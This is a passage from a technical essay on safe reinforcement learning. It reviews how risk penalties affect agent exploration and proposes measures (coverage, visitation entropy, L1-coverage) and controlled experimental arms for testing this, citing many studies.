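|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | Worst 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
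| PointGoal1, limit 10 | Worst 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | Worst 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | Worst 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, limit 720 | Worst 5% | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

In the four navigation rows, the differences in return are smaller than the reported standard deviations. The CityLearn gain is larger, but about the size of WCSAC's standard deviation of 119. These results are consistent with better exploration but are only weak evidence for it.

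### Curiosity about the penalty

Disagreement and error in a set of networks can also serve as a reward. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, but gently. They defined impact m as the increase in force from one step to the next and subtracted

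m · (1 − a), with a = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

so an impact of 1 newton carried a penalty of 0.12 and an impact of 4 newtons a penalty of 3.93. With this penalty alone, the hand learned to avoid touching anything. It had encountered the penalty before it ever earned the reward.

They then added a surprise bonus, given when five networks predicted the hand's next state badly. The hand explored unusual finger positions but rarely touched anything, and it still failed to learn the task. The general novelty bonuses E3B and NovelD had worked in MysteryPath, where reaching a new tile was itself progress, but a hand can find plenty of novelty without going near the block.

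What worked was curiosity about the penalty itself. Here the networks predict the penalty, and the agent receives a bonus only when the penalty is above zero, so it has to touch something:

bonus = a′ × (surprise + size of the penalty)

The factor a′ falls from near 1 for small penalties to near 0 for large ones. In one of the paper's settings, with the midpoint at a penalty of 2, the bonus offsets about 98% of the penalty for a 1-newton impact and 2% for a 4-newton impact. The agent can therefore learn about gentle contact with almost no net penalty but still has a reason to avoid hard impacts.

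In simulation, agents with this bonus learned to press the block as quickly as agents with no penalty, and with smaller impacts. The bonus also worked best in a test on a real robot hand, with three seeds. But Huang and colleagues did not test the refund without the surprise, so some of the benefit may come from a lower penalty on gentle touches.

They also examined exploration without any task reward. The largest impact per attempt was between 5 and 15 newtons with ordinary curiosity and no penalty, and between 0 and 5 newtons once they added the penalty. These figures leave out attempts with no contact, so they show that the penalised hands touched things more gently, but not whether the hands touched them as often.

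### Making coverage the objective

If a designer cares mainly about exploration, it can become the objective, with the risk penalty as a restriction on it. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise

H − β · max(0, cost − limit)²

where H is the entropy of the agent's visits to pairs of states and actions, −Σ μ log μ, and μ is the share of its discounted time spent on each pair. There is no task reward. H is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly, so standing still is no longer an attractive way to avoid the penalty.

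The squared penalty is zero until the cost exceeds the limit, whereas λ·c penalizes the agent from the first hazard onward. Keeping an agent out of a few places also doesn't necessarily reduce its coverage much. In the warehouse, 30 cells with four moves each make 120 cell-move pairs. If the robot could visit all the pairs equally often, H would be log 120, or 4.79. Excluding the two stair cells would lower H to log 112, or 4.72.

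The agent collects a batch of episodes, estimates μ from it and gives each pair a temporary reward, which is higher for rarer pairs. It then subtracts the penalty's contribution and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. Over many rounds, this shifts the policy towards rarely visited pairs that it can reach without breaking the limit.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, with enough episodes, the final policy has expected entropy within ε of the best possible under the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε on average. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that some finite multiplier can represent the constraint exactly. The number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many episodes. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, so earlier policies may break the limit while the agent is learning.

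Across ten seeds in a grid world with a safety constraint, the method's entropy was only slightly below that of an agent with no constraint. During the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92% of its saved policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for a method that used an adaptive multiplier and oscillated around the limit. A larger β mainly slowed training, which took about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100. Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further barely changed the final entropy.

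This is good evidence that an agent can explore broadly under a penalty when exploration is its only goal. An agent that also has a task may still neglect the states that contain the best solution, and a broad exploration policy doesn't guarantee that a later learner will find that solution.

### Direct measurements and inferences from scores

| Study | What the method changes | Direct measurement of exploration | Evidence from scores |
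|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | The objective | Entropy of visits, with and without the constraint | None, because there is no task reward |
| Mani and colleagues | What the agent observes | States visited, but only with true distances to danger | Higher returns and usually fewer failures with learned estimates |
| Huang and colleagues | The bonus | Size of impacts, leaving out attempts without contact | The hand learns tasks it had failed under the penalty alone |
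| McCarthy and colleagues | How the agent picks training actions | None | More runs end on the long path; small differences in return elsewhere |
| Stooke and colleagues | How the penalty weight moves | None | High returns with fewer violations |
| Ma and colleagues | The size of a penalty on uncertainty | None | Higher returns than with fixed penalties, and fewer violations |

Only Wolf and colleagues measured exploration directly both with and without the restriction, which is the comparison needed to test the original claim. Exploration could also count as preserved if the agent remains as likely to find a good solution, and the maze results for ORAC come close to testing this. But they record where each run ended, so they don't distinguish a run that found the long path and later abandoned it from one that never found it.

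## How to measure exploration

The return is a poor measure of exploration, even for an agent that does nothing but explore. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of random push on a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The average return was −30.2 when the pushes were independent from step to step and −30.4 when they tended to continue in one direction. But three standard learning algorithms learned the task when they explored with the persistent pushes and failed when they explored with the independent ones.

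To measure exploration directly, an experimenter needs a log of the episode, state, action, reward and risk signal at every training step. Different measures computed from this log often give conflicting results.

### Coverage and visitation entropy

State coverage is the simplest measure:

coverage = states visited at least once / reachable states

Suppose two agents each visit every cell of a 100-cell floor, so both have 100% coverage. Agent A walks a fixed loop and spends the same time in each cell. Agent B spends 90% of its time in ten cells and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 90.

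Visitation entropy, which Wolf and colleagues maximised over pairs of states and actions, separates them. For states alone it is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of all visits that go to state s, and log is the natural logarithm. For A, every p(s) is 0.01 and H is log 100, or 4.61. For B, p(s) is 0.09 in each favourite cell and about 0.0011 in each of the others, so

H = 0.9 × 2.41 + 0.1 × 6.80 = 2.85

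The quantity e^H is the effective number of cells. It is 100 for A and about 17 for B, so B spreads its visits about as widely as an agent that divides its time evenly among 17 cells. To compare floors of different sizes, researchers often divide H by its maximum, which gives 1 for A and 0.62 for B.

In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) found the same disagreement in trained agents. They compared their own method of choosing where to explore next with random exploration and two earlier methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, using 20 seeds. On three grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, but their entropies differed substantially. Across nearly all the tasks combined, an AdaGoal run had a 51% chance of beating a DISCOVER run on coverage and a 60% chance on entropy, so the two methods would have looked about equal if only coverage had been reported.

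Low entropy does not always mean that an agent explored poorly, however. In a pendulum task, the entropy of SUN's own agent fell during training because the agent had to pass through the same slow positions repeatedly to build up speed for the rare ones. B may also have explored well, since its visit counts would be the same if it had explored the whole floor evenly for the first ninth of training and then settled on a ten-cell route to the goal. The experimenter can check for this by computing the entropy for successive stretches of training instead of once at the end.

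Coverage also needs a denominator, and in many environments nobody knows how many states are reachable. One way round this is the Chao1 estimate:

estimated states = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of distinct states seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. *StateCraft* (2026) applies it to recordings of clicking through generated file systems. With 5,615 states seen, 890 of them once and 530 twice, the estimate is 6,362, so the recordings cover 88% of it. Yet the sessions in the same study reached only 9.6% of the folders on average. Chao1 estimates how many states the same behaviour would eventually turn up, which may be far fewer than the agent could reach. For a penalised agent this error is serious. If the agent shuttles between four safe cells, it soon has no cells that it has seen only once, and its estimated coverage is 100%.

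### Policy entropy

The policy entropy in one state is

−Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the usual figure is the average over the states the agent visits. The log must contain the action probabilities as well as the chosen actions.

A third agent, C, stays in the four cells of one corner of the floor, which are known to be safe. It picks at random among the moves that keep it there, including moves into the walls, which leave it in place. Its policy entropy is 1.13, or 81% of the maximum for four moves, and its coverage is 4%. A follows a fixed loop, so its policy entropy is 0. C therefore has much higher policy entropy than A, even though C explores the least and A the most. The frozen agents in MysteryPath behaved like C.

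*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four exploration bonuses on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid games, with five seeds and 40 million training frames per run. When the agents received the games as images, most failed on all but the easiest game, and their policy entropy stayed high throughout. When the agents received a compact code for each cell instead, the best-performing bonus rewarded them for reaching rarely visited states. The policy entropy of agents trained with that bonus dropped quickly because they had found a good route and settled on it.

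High coverage did not guarantee high returns either. One of the four bonuses, DIAYN, rewards an agent for developing behaviours that a second network can tell apart. With the compact codes, DIAYN agents had the highest coverage in three of the four games but generally the lowest returns. Maps of their visits showed clusters in corners and other easily recognised places.

### Distance from an even spread

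Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, proposed measuring how far an agent's visits are from a perfectly even spread. Write U for the even spread, Q for the agent's visits and D(P‖Q) for Σ P log(P/Q), the relative entropy. Their measure is

X = −D(U‖Q) − D(Q‖U)

A scores 0, the best possible. For B each term is 1.76, so it scores −3.52. The first term grows when the agent neglects some states, and the second grows when it concentrates on a few. A single unvisited cell makes the first term infinite, so on a grid the experimenter has to add a small count to every cell, and the size of that count affects the result. The even spread is only a default target, and Hollenstein and colleagues suggest a different one when the designer roughly knows where the goal lies. With a risk penalty, an even spread over the acceptable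 states is a natural choice.

Entropy and relative entropy treat all states alike, including states that no policy can reach more than occasionally. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, compare the agent's data with what other policies could have collected. For a given time step, their L1-Coverage is the largest value, over all policies π, of the average under π of

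d^π(s,a) / (d(s,a) + ε · d^π(s,a))

Here d^π(s,a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at that step, and d(s,a) is the same probability averaged over the agent's own policies. A lower value is better. The small number ε keeps the value from exceeding 1/ε. L1-coverability is the lowest value that any mixture of policies can achieve. It describes the environment, so it gives a standard for judging the agent's value.

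We can apply this to the 100 cells if we ignore the actions and assume that each agent's shares of visits are the same at every time step and that, for any cell, some policy can be in it. The most demanding policy then goes to the cell the agent visits least. With ε = 0.001, A scores 1/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 100% | 100% | 4% |
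| Visitation entropy | 4.61 | 2.85 | 1.36 |
| Effective number of cells | 100 | 17 | 4 |
| Policy entropy (maximum 1.39) | 0 | Depends on how it moves | 1.13 |
| Relative entropy measure | 0 | −3.52 | −∞ |
| L1-Coverage (lower is better) | 91 | 474 | 1,000 |

Now suppose one of B's neglected cells is so slippery that no policy is in it more than 1% of the time. For a policy that aims for it, the cell adds only about 0.09 to L1-Coverage, whereas a measure based on the least visited cell would count it at full weight. L1-Coverage is difficult to compute because it requires a search over all policies, and the experimenter has to know the environment's transitions. Amortila and colleagues note that in an unknown environment it may be impossible to evaluate such a measure without exploring first. L1-Coverage therefore suits small simulators best.

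### What the agent found

The measures so far describe where an agent went. Two others record whether it came across a good solution.

Time to first success is the number of training steps before the agent first completes the task acceptably. A first success can be luck, so Kayal and colleagues also logged the second and third. If some runs never succeed, the average depends on how the experimenter counts them, as it did in McCarthy and colleagues' comparison of ORAC with WCSAC. If each failed run is counted as the full length of training, training for longer raises the average. Plotting the share of runs that have succeeded by each step avoids having to assign a time to failed runs.

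Counting the distinct solutions found requires a log of the whole path of every successful episode and a rule for when two paths differ. *Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, reports the number of paths and the average Hausdorff distance between those that end in the same state. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. In the warehouse, the route through the side passage and the same route with a one-cell wobble are one cell apart by this measure. A threshold of two cells would count them as one solution, while exact comparison would count hundreds of solutions for a robot that wobbles often. The count should cover all of training. Pass@k samples answers from a trained model, so it misses solutions that the model found during training but no longer produces.

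### Continuous states and images

A robot arm's position is a set of continuous numbers, so a state almost never repeats exactly. The usual remedy is to divide each dimension into bins. Yang and colleagues used 50 bins per dimension, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions but about 39 trillion in eight. For a lunar lander whose state has eight dimensions, they therefore estimated the entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, which is shorter where visits are dense.

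Errors in such estimates can be hard to notice. In 2020, Hollenstein and colleagues tested several measures on artificial 25-dimensional data, where they knew how well the data filled the space, to see which gave sensible results. Bin counts were useless because even two bins per dimension make over 33 million bins. Another measure, the average side length of the smallest box containing all the data, came close to its maximum almost at once and then hardly changed. When the data formed two clusters that moved apart, neither this measure nor one based on total variance accounted for the large empty region between them.

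The relative entropy measure did better, but its results depended on the estimator. When many points lay at the edges of the space, as they might for an agent that keeps running into walls, only one of the two estimators showed the expected drop. The other did better on the separated clusters. An experimenter should therefore report which estimator they used, and use it with the same settings for every agent.

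Exploration is harder still to measure from images, because almost every image is new, which makes counts nearly equal everywhere and therefore uninformative. Kayal and colleagues tried counting compressed codes of the images, but the resulting bonus did poorly on most games. If the experimenter compares agents through learned features, they should use the same frozen feature network for all of them, because otherwise a difference in coverage may only reflect a difference between networks. It is easier to use a simulator to log each agent's true position, as Kayal and colleagues did on their grid even when the agent itself saw only images. True positions are also useful in their empty room, where many different positions produce the same observation.

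More coverage does not always improve performance. In the study with the car in the valley, Hollenstein and colleagues also trained agents on five other control tasks. More action noise generally raised coverage, but in most of the tasks higher coverage went with worse performance. In those tasks the agents did better by exploring close to what already worked, so a moderate drop in coverage under a penalty may not hurt performance.

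### Language agents

For an agent that types commands and reads replies, the natural things to count are distinct observations and repeated actions. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines action diversity as the number of distinct actions divided by the length of the episode, and the action repetition rate as the share of steps spent on the three most frequent actions. It defines the same two measures for observations. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, opening the same drawer eight times, walking to the desk five times, looking around four times and doing three other things once each. Its action diversity is 6/20, or 30%, and its repetition rate is 17/20, or 85%. Long episodes lower the diversity because the agent runs out of new things to do, so agents that finish early look more exploratory than they are.

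*DORA Explorer* (2026) counts loops, in which the agent repeats an action after the same observation, and checks whether the agent escapes within three steps. Its proposed method more than doubled the number of distinct observations in two text games, but scores stayed low in two other environments, ALFWorld and Jericho.

All these counts depend on which states or replies are treated as the same. Dupty and colleagues could match replies exactly because ALFWorld draws them from fixed templates. They point out that free-form text needs a similarity measure, since the same state can be worded differently. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In 1,721 customer-support conversations about phone problems, agents wrote 22,538 messages, of which 18,254 were distinct even after numbers and identifiers were removed. When a program reduced each moment to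 the kind of problem, whether it was fixed, what blocked a fix and which check came next, only 69 distinct states remained. The agents therefore repeated few messages but kept returning to the same states. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) notes that if the state in a model's reasoning is all the text so far, no state can occur twice in one attempt, so counting states is meaningless until they are grouped by their logical content.

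Varied observations can also be uninformative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. Some common exploration bonuses favour play, even though its long stream of varied observations teaches the agent nothing about the alarm that it would not also learn by inspecting.

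Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by whether one agent's history could replace another's. An agent that learned an answer by inspecting could replace the history of an agent that played and saw random digits, because it could generate such digits itself. The playing agent has no way to recover the answer it missed. Visitation entropy does not meet this criterion. In a three-state example, every policy that maximises it picks an uninformative state at random and stays there. Counting distinct observations also rewards uninformative randomness, so a language agent that keeps calling a random-number tool would score well.

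### Separating acceptable from harmful states

A single coverage figure for all states does not separate a risk penalty's intended effect from its side effects. Suppose ten of the 100 cells are harmful, and two penalised agents each cover 88 cells. The first covers 87 of the 90 harmless cells and one harmful cell, so it avoids nearly all the harm and misses only three harmless cells. The second covers 78 harmless cells and all ten harmful ones, so it misses 12 harmless cells and avoids no harm.

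Experimenters should therefore report exploration of acceptable and harmful states separately. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) similarly computes coverage only over states that a demonstrator visits with at least some minimum probability. For entropy, the experimenter divides the visits to each acceptable state by the total visits to acceptable states and applies the usual formula, which gives a maximum of log 90, or 4.50. For harmful states, the number of visits is more useful than coverage because coverage ignores repeat visits.

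The experimenter should classify states as harmful or harmless before training, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that whatever the penalised agent neglected was dangerous anyway. The classification should be based on actual harm, not on the risk signal c. If a learned predictor wrongly flags six harmless cells and the experimenter classifies cells by its scores, those six count as harmful, and the results miss the loss of exploration that the experiment should detect. The experimenter should also report results separately for harmless states that carry a penalty, because unwanted losses are most likely there.

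An agent may have to pass through harmful states to reach any good solution. To check for this, the experimenter removes the harmful cells from the map and sees which cells the agent can still reach. Suppose one of the ten harmful cells is the only doorway to a room of 20 acceptable cells. An agent that never enters a harmful cell can then cover at most 70 of the 90 acceptable cells, or 78%, however well it explores. If every good solution is in that room, the agent can't reach any of them under a standard that allows no harmful states.

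The designer has to decide in advance whether passing through the doorway is tolerable. If it is, the experimenter lists the doorway separately as a necessary crossing, and reports how many such crossings there are and how often each agent makes them. If not, the experimenter removes the room from the denominator for every agent. The map will not show harm that only beginners suffer, as the novice robot did at the crossing, so the experimenter should log when in training each harmful visit happened.

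### Proposed and executed actions

Many designers combine a penalty with a filter that replaces unsafe actions. A common filter executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. If the safe limit for steering is 0.5, then proposals of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 all become 0.5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The three proposals earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 0.6 was closer to the safe limit than 0.9.

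When a safety filter can correct an agent's actions, the experimenter needs to log both the actions the agent proposes and the actions that are executed. The filter may replace many different proposals with the same action, which is called aliasing, so a log of proposals alone would show more variety than the environment received. With only the executed actions, the agent would look cautious even if its policy proposed something dangerous at every step. Markgraf and colleagues report that designers often counter aliasing with a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. This penalty reduces the reward for proposals that are never executed, so only a log of proposals can show how the agent responds to it.

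### A minimum set

For each seed, an experimenter should report at least the coverage and visitation entropy of the acceptable states, both as curves over training, and the number of visits to harmful states. They should also report the number of distinct acceptable solutions found and the time to the first one, and clearly mark runs that found none. For a language agent, they should replace cell counts with counts of distinct observations and repeated actions, and decide beforehand which observations and actions count as the same. If the experiment uses a filter, they should also report the share of proposed actions that the filter changed. Policy entropy is easy to log and helps diagnose a failed run, but it should never be the only evidence that an agent explored.

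## The comparisons an experiment needs

Coverage and entropy measure how much a penalised agent explored, but they don't explain why. If the agent explored less than another, the cause could be where the penalty applied, how large it was, how it changed the learning algorithm's calculations, or something unrelated to the penalty. To separate these causes, the experimenter trains several versions of the same agent that each differ in one respect. Each version is called an arm, as in a medical trial.

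### The arms

The basic comparison is with the same agent at λ = 0, using the same network, learning algorithm and random seed. The two logs should match step for step until the first penalty enters an update. If they diverge earlier, something other than the penalty differs between the runs. The λ = 0 run also shows how hard the task is. In MysteryPath, the memory networks reached the goal in only 14% to 20% of test episodes without a penalty, so a low score with the penalty would have been weak evidence by itself that the penalty had an effect.

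An experiment needs to test several penalty weights. The robot at the crossing keeps practising at λ = 0.03 and stops at λ = 1, so an experimenter who tried only one of these would reach the wrong general conclusion. Values such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 can cover the range from a penalty too small to matter to one that stops the agent completely. The experimenter can plot exploration of acceptable states against visits to harmful ones, with a point for each λ. The designer wants a range of λ that reduces harmful visits without reducing exploration of acceptable states.

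A penalty makes risky steps less attractive, but it also makes the agent's rewards lower and noisier. To tell these effects apart, the experimenter gives a control agent penalties of the same size and frequency at random times. A robot that crosses in half its episodes hits a hazard in a quarter of all episodes. The control robot therefore loses λ in a random quarter of its episodes, whether it crossed or stayed. Crossing and staying then each lose 0.25λ on average, so crossing keeps its advantage of 0.02 however large λ is. If the control robot keeps practising and the penalised robot stops, the placement of the penalty is the cause. If both stop, the size or noise of the penalties is enough to explain it.

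The frequencies have to match throughout training, because a penalised robot soon meets fewer hazards. The experimenter can count the penalties in each 1,000 steps of the penalised run and scatter the same number over the same 1,000 steps of the control. On average this amounts to a constant penalty on every step, which Sun and colleagues found can encourage exploration. A second control therefore puts the penalty on two randomly chosen harmless cells instead of the two stair cells. Its frequency depends on where the robot goes and will not match exactly, so both controls are worth running.

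Malegaonkar and colleagues made a related comparison between two versions of MysteryPath. One gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the hidden path. The other was meant to give rewards about as often, but only for returning to known tiles. Without an exploration bonus, GatedDeltaNet reached the goal in 67% of test episodes with the first version and 2% with the second. This suggests that which behavior is rewarded matters more than how often rewards are given. But the rewards also differed in size by a factor of 128, and the second version rewarded known tiles rather than random ones, so a random control could give a different result.

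The next arm uses the potential-based version of the same risk signal, which subtracts reward when the agent enters a risky state and adds it back when the agent leaves. Under an ordinary penalty, an agent may visit fewer states because it has correctly learned that a route is no longer worth taking. The potential-based version leaves the best policy unchanged, so if exploration still drops, the cause is the learning process.

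Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers (stores of past steps that the agent learns from repeatedly) and reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that can affect such guarantees. If a risk predictor changes during training, a stored step may carry an old charge and the next step a new refund, so the experimenter should freeze the predictor. Clipping rewards can also stop the charge and the refund from cancelling. If a program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the staircase route's shaped rewards of 0, −4.5, +5 and +10 become 0, −1, +1 and +1. The route then returns 0.64, compared with 0.73 for clipped rewards without shaping.

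To find out whether a bonus makes up for a penalty, an experimenter needs four arms: neither, penalty only, bonus only, and both. GatedDeltaNet's success rate in MysteryPath was 0.17 with neither, 0.63 with only the E3B bonus, and 0.58 with both. The penalty lowered the rate by 0.05 with the bonus and by 0.17 without it, but comparing only the "neither" and "both" arms would not have shown this harm. Wu and colleagues changed the racing car's bonus and penalty together, so they had only two of the four arms and could not calculate these effects.

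A bonus can also hurt performance. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded progress along the path, adding the E3B bonus lowered the scores of four of the five memory networks by 0.08 to 0.14. The arm with the bonus therefore may not show the best the agent could do.

One arm should have no penalty but deliberately reduced exploration, for example by cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.02 or making a softmax policy less random. If the exploration measures don't differ between this agent and the ordinary one, they would probably miss a similar loss caused by a penalty. Testing several levels of ε also helps readers interpret the size of the penalty's effect, because "the penalty reduced coverage about as much as halving ε" is easier to judge than a difference of four percentage points.

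The last arm replaces the penalty with an action filter, which keeps the agent out of harmful states without changing the reward. If the agent explores acceptable states less with the penalty but not with the filter, losing access to harmful states did not cause the drop. If it explores them less with both, it may need to pass through harmful states to reach acceptable ones, or the filter may be blocking too many actions.

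*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example of a filter that blocks too much. The agent's average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy within that limit takes a risky action half the time, and its average cost and average reward are both 0.5. A conventional filter checks each action separately and forbids the risky one, so it rules out the best safe policy. The paper's alternative sets a limit on expected cost and shifts the agent's choices towards the safest known action only when they would exceed that limit. It relies on a learned estimate of cost, so safety during training depends on how accurate that estimate is. An experimenter who uses a strict filter should first check that it still allows a good solution.

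### Swapping the data

A penalised agent may find a good solution and then not use it because the penalty makes it less rewarding, so the agent's final behaviour is weak evidence of how well it explored. To test exploration separately, the experimenter can train a second agent, without the penalty, on the data the first one collected.

The experimenter runs each arm for the same number of steps and logs every state, action and next state. The experimenter then replaces the rewards the agents received with the task reward, recalculated for every step. Next, the experimenter trains identical new learners, one on each dataset, using offline reinforcement learning, in which learners don't act in the environment. Because the learners have the same objective, any difference in their test scores comes from the data or from chance.

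In the warehouse, a robot trained at λ = 5 ends up taking the side passage for a return of 5.90, while an unpenalised robot takes the staircase for 7.29. If the penalised robot crossed the stairs a few times early on, a fresh learner can recover the staircase route from that robot's data and also get 7.29. In that case, the gap came from the reward, not from poor exploration.

Testing with the task reward alone can miss another gap in exploration. Suppose a second penalised robot also crossed the stairs early on but never found the side passage, and ended up taking the long aisle. A fresh learner trained on its data would still get 7.29 from the staircase, so the test would not show that the passage was missing. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with the penalised reward, using the same λ for every dataset. At λ = 5, the staircase yields only 2.79, so a learner trained on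 the first robot's data would take the passage for 5.90, while one trained on the second robot's data would take the aisle for 3.87.

Researchers already judge exploration in this way. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, call the procedure "collect, relabel, learn". They had eight exploration methods and a purely random agent each collect data on simulated robots for a million steps, with no task reward. They then added task rewards to the data and trained five kinds of learner on it. They also compared data from a two-legged walker that had explored freely with data from one that had trained only to stand. Averaged over four tasks, including standing, learners scored 106% higher with the exploratory data.

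Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, show that an agent can collect better data than its behaviour suggests. In a small grid, an exploration bonus led the agent to discover a route under a wall, while its recorded demonstrations all went over it. The agent's policy remained poor because the agent was still pursuing the bonus. Their method therefore trains a separate policy on all the data, using only the task reward. A risk penalty could distort the agent's final policy in the same way as the bonus.

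The most serious limit of this test is that it is hard for an agent to learn from data another agent collected. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical agents on Atari games. The active agent played and learned, while the passive one learned from the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent usually did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents chose different best actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

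Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem mainly to actions that are rare in the data. A network can overestimate the value of such an action, and a passive agent cannot correct the mistake by trying the action. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly. A larger store of data helped somewhat but mostly delayed the decline.

This can mislead the comparison, because a penalised agent may have visited every important state but tried fewer different actions there, and a fresh learner could then fail on data that contains a good solution. In a small environment, the experimenter can avoid neural networks by mapping all the recorded moves and calculating the best route through them. In a large one, it helps to use several kinds of learner and to check the log for complete successful episodes. Training a fresh learner on the λ = 0 data and comparing it with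 the agent that collected the data shows how much performance is lost through passive learning when there is no penalty, though the loss may differ in the penalised arm.

The choice of learning algorithm can change the result. Yarats and colleagues found that, on exploratory data, TD3, which was not designed for fixed datasets, usually beat three algorithms that were. In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with only one learning algorithm and three seeds per dataset, and they warn that they could not fully separate the algorithm's weaknesses from those of the data.

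They also found that the size of a dataset predicted the learner's score better than any statistic of the rewards in it, so the datasets must be the same size. Below about 100,000 steps, data from a random agent was about as useful as data from the exploration methods, so a data-swap test with short runs could easily miss a real difference.

Successes may also be too rare to learn from. If 10 steps in a million earn a reward, a random batch of 256 steps contains one about once in 400 batches. Mark and colleagues address this by drawing a fixed share of training examples from the rewarded steps. The share should be the same in every arm of the experiment. Resampling cannot help when there are no successes at all, which would be the case for about two-thirds of the penalised robots at the crossing.

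Finally, the test measures how useful data is for a particular task, and broad exploration doesn't always produce the most useful data. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Yarats and colleagues got better results from random data than from any of the eight exploration methods. Those methods had moved the arm outside its workspace, while random movements kept the hand near its starting point. The experimenter should therefore interpret the test result alongside the coverage figures.

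### Choosing the environments

A penalty that does no harm on one task may stop the agent on another, so the experimenter needs at least three environments.

In one, the best solution lies beyond a risky stretch that a skilled agent can cross safely, as at the crossing. The experimenter should subtract reward for waiting here, so that the agent can't avoid the risky stretch without a loss.

A second environment keeps the same map but removes the waiting penalty. At the crossing, a penalty of 0.5 for staying put should keep the robot practising at λ = 1, whereas without it the robot should stop practising. Because the environments differ only in this penalty, a difference in exploration can be attributed to having a place to wait without penalty. Agents froze in MysteryPath, which had such a place, but not in MemoryS13, which also had an action with no penalty, so the experimenter should record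 how often an untrained agent succeeds.

In the third case, the risk is unrelated to the goal. The staircase could stand in a far corner of the warehouse, away from every good route and every passage. A well-placed penalty should barely reduce the robot's exploration of acceptable cells here. If exploration falls by more than that, a risk predictor may be flagging harmless cells, a neural network may be generalising from the stairs to places that merely look similar, or there may be a mistake in the set-up.

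The tasks also need to be hard enough to reveal a drop in exploration. In a task where a simulated arm catches a ball in a cup, Lambert and colleagues found that learners scored 943 when given data from a random agent and 986 when given data from an agent trained on the task. In a version with a more restricted start and a rarer reward, the scores were 0 and 975. An experiment on the easy version would barely show a drop in exploration, because acting at random already finds what the agent needs.

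### Keeping the arms comparable

All arms should get the same number of environment steps. If they got the same number of episodes instead, a frozen agent would get more experience than a successful one, because it runs each episode to the time limit while the successful agent finishes early.

Tuning effort should be equal too. A penalised agent has an extra setting, λ, so researchers can easily end up giving it more attempts. Malegaonkar and colleagues used the same settings for every network in each environment, and one bonus weight from a single sweep. This is even-handed, though the shared settings may suit one arm better. Alternatively, researchers can try the same number of settings for each arm, using seeds they exclude from the final comparison.

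Reward scaling is easier to overlook. Many programs divide each reward by the standard deviation of recent rewards. When the robot at the crossing starts out, with an even chance of crossing, 1% of its episodes earn 1. At λ = 0, the standard deviation of reward per episode is about 0.1, so a success counts as about 10 after scaling. At λ = 1, a quarter of the episodes also lose 1, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.45 and lowers the scaled reward for a success to about 2.2. The penalty therefore cuts the scaled reward for success by more than three quarters, in addition to discouraging attempts. The random-penalty control would reveal this effect because its rewards have nearly the same spread. The experimenter can also prevent it by using one fixed scale for every arm.

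The log should begin with the first step of training. A penalised agent may do most of its exploring before the penalty starts to affect its behaviour, and a log that starts later would omit both what the agent discovered early on and when its exploration dropped.

### Two published comparisons

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. Two recent ablations include a risk penalty, and each has some of the arms described above.

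In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to map areas of 50 by 50 cells with 45 round obstacles. Its policy is a neural network that represents nearby cells and the edges of the known map as a graph and learns how heavily to weight each one. A filter replaces any unsafe move with the safe move closest in direction.

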